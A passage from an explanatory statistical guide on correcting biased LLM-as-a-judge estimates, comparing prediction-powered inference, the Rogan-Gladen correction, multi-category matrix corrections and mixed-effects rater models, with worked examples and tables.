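estimate = human average on the sample + *λ* × (grader's average on unlabeled answers − grader's average on the sample)

Setting *λ* (lambda) to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 removes the grader's influence. The best value here is about 0.36, which gives 7.0 + 0.36 × (15 − 14.5) = 7.2%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, in large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that the best tuning makes it more precise still. Their formulas give these approximate margins for the example with 200 random human labels:

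| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±3.1 |

The researchers would get a more precise result from the human labels alone than from either Rogan-Gladen or the ordinary version. The tuned version improves on the human labels alone by about as much as labeling another 67 answers would.

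Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone can work better. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that both must be at least about 85% before Rogan-Gladen can be more precise than human labels alone, even when the true share is 50%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

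### Which correction should researchers use?

The choice depends mainly on where the human labels come from. Prediction-powered inference is better if people label a random sample of the study's answers, because it is more precise.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the labeled answers come from a set where a different share of answers take a position, as long as the grader's error rates are the same. Suppose the researchers reuse labels from an older study in which half the answers took a position. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the grader would have found positions in 45% of those answers, 5 points below the human figure. Ordinary prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to the grader's 15% for the new answers, giving 20%. Rogan-Gladen would still give the true share, 7.1%.

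Rogan-Gladen works badly with a weak grader because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero when the grader is little better than chance. In simulations by Chen and colleagues where sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned prediction-powered inference. The tuned method gives the grader's scores less weight as the grader gets weaker, until it uses little more than the human labels.

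Both papers also tested the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes. Chen and colleagues had only about 40 to 50 labeled comparisons for each pair of models, and their graders were often weak. Their 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for the tuned method. Lee and colleagues got 95% Rogan-Gladen intervals only 18 to 27 points wide, most likely because their models, which date from 2023, differed more in quality and were easier to judge. Lee and colleagues may also have had more labels.

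No correction makes up for a very small sample. If 7.1% of answers take a position, a random sample of 20 has a 23% chance of containing none, in which case the researchers cannot use it to estimate the grader's sensitivity.

### What if one model hedges more than another?

A comparison between models can be wrong if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's answers. Suppose two models each take a position in 30% of their answers, but one states its positions plainly and the other hedges. The grader's specificity is 0.90 for both models, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for the plainly stated positions and 0.60 for the hedged ones.

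| | Plain model | Hedging model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Grader's raw share | 34% | 25% | 9 points |
| Corrected with a shared sensitivity of 0.75 | 36.9% | 23.1% | 13.8 points |
| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The shared correction makes the false gap larger, because it divides the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.65.

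The same thing happened with real data in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Fiedler had Mistral Large grade the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to test questions with known answers, then estimated how much more accurate Gemma was. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology (true gap +4.8) | Math (true gap +0.3) |
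|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction favored the wrong model with high confidence. The grader's *Youden's J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The tuned method favored the right model but overstated the gap, and its interval missed the true value. Because the grader was so weak, this method relied mainly on the labeled questions, which may have differed by chance from the rest.

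Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same correction for both models, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In math, the interval for the difference included zero (−0.25 to 0.02), yet the shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Two models can also have the same J but very different errors, such as a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 for one and the reverse for the other. Researchers should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

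Separate samples for each model take more work, but they are the safest choice when models hedge differently. Lee and colleagues also suggest making separate error tables for different styles of answer. An opinion study could use a phrase search to divide answers into hedged and plain, correct each group's share, and combine the corrected shares.

### What about three or more categories?

With more categories, researchers need to know how often the grader gives each label to each kind of answer. Suppose the validation sample gives these rates:

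| Grader's label | Real position | Really non-committal | Real refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Non-committal | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Refusal | 0% | 20% | 90% |

The grader labels 32% of all answers as positions, 42% as non-committal and 26% as refusals. If the true shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, then

0.32 = 0.7*a* + 0.1*b*

0.42 = 0.3*a* + 0.7*b* + 0.1*c*

0.26 = 0.2*b* + 0.9*c*

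Solving these equations gives 40% positions, 40% non-committal answers and 20% refusals. In matrix form, **p** = **Mθ**, where **M** is the table of rates, so the correction is **θ** = **M**⁻¹**p**. With two categories, this is the Rogan-Gladen formula.

The number of error rates grows from 2 with two categories to 6 with three and 30 with six. In a simulation with 1,000 items and 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues tested a grader that used the middle of a six-point scale too often. One middle category had 250 items, but the grader counted 312, and the correction reduced this to 265. The other had 300 items, and the correction changed the grader's count from 322 to 280, an error nearly as large in the opposite direction. Merging rare categories first makes the correction more stable.

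Prediction-powered inference is simpler to extend to several categories. Researchers can treat each category as a separate yes/no question and add the human-minus-grader difference for that category to the grader's share. In the ordinary version, the corrected shares still add up to 100%.

### Modeling the effects of raters and target models

A statistical model can estimate the differences between target models and the grader's errors together. *Skewed Score* (Dubois and others, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes this approach. For stance scores, a simple version is

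score = baseline + target model's effect + rater's effect + extra effect of that rater with that target model + error

For yes/no labels, the same terms predict the log-odds of a "yes". The extra effect, called an *interaction*, shows whether the grader treats one target model differently from another. Suppose these are the average stance scores for the same answers:

| | People | Grader |
|---|---|---|
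| Model 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 5 |

The grader scores Model 1 a point higher than people do but agrees with them about Model 2, so it doubles the gap that people found between the models. If it had scored both models a point higher, the gap would have been correct, and its disagreement with people would have been only a rater effect.

These statistical models can also include effects for the question, the answer's length or its amount of hedging. If there are many target models with only a few human labels each, the statistical model can pull its estimates of the grader's error on each target model towards their average. This makes the estimates more stable, but it may hide a target model on which the grader's error is unusual. The statistical model also can't detect a mistake that the grader and the people share.

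Klem and Peters used a related model to test whether the effect of access mode varied between chatbots. Their model accounted for repeated use of the same prompts but had no term for the grader, so a grader error that was more common with website replies would look like a real difference between access modes. Researchers could estimate that error directly by adding the human ratings from the validation sample and an interaction between rater and access mode.
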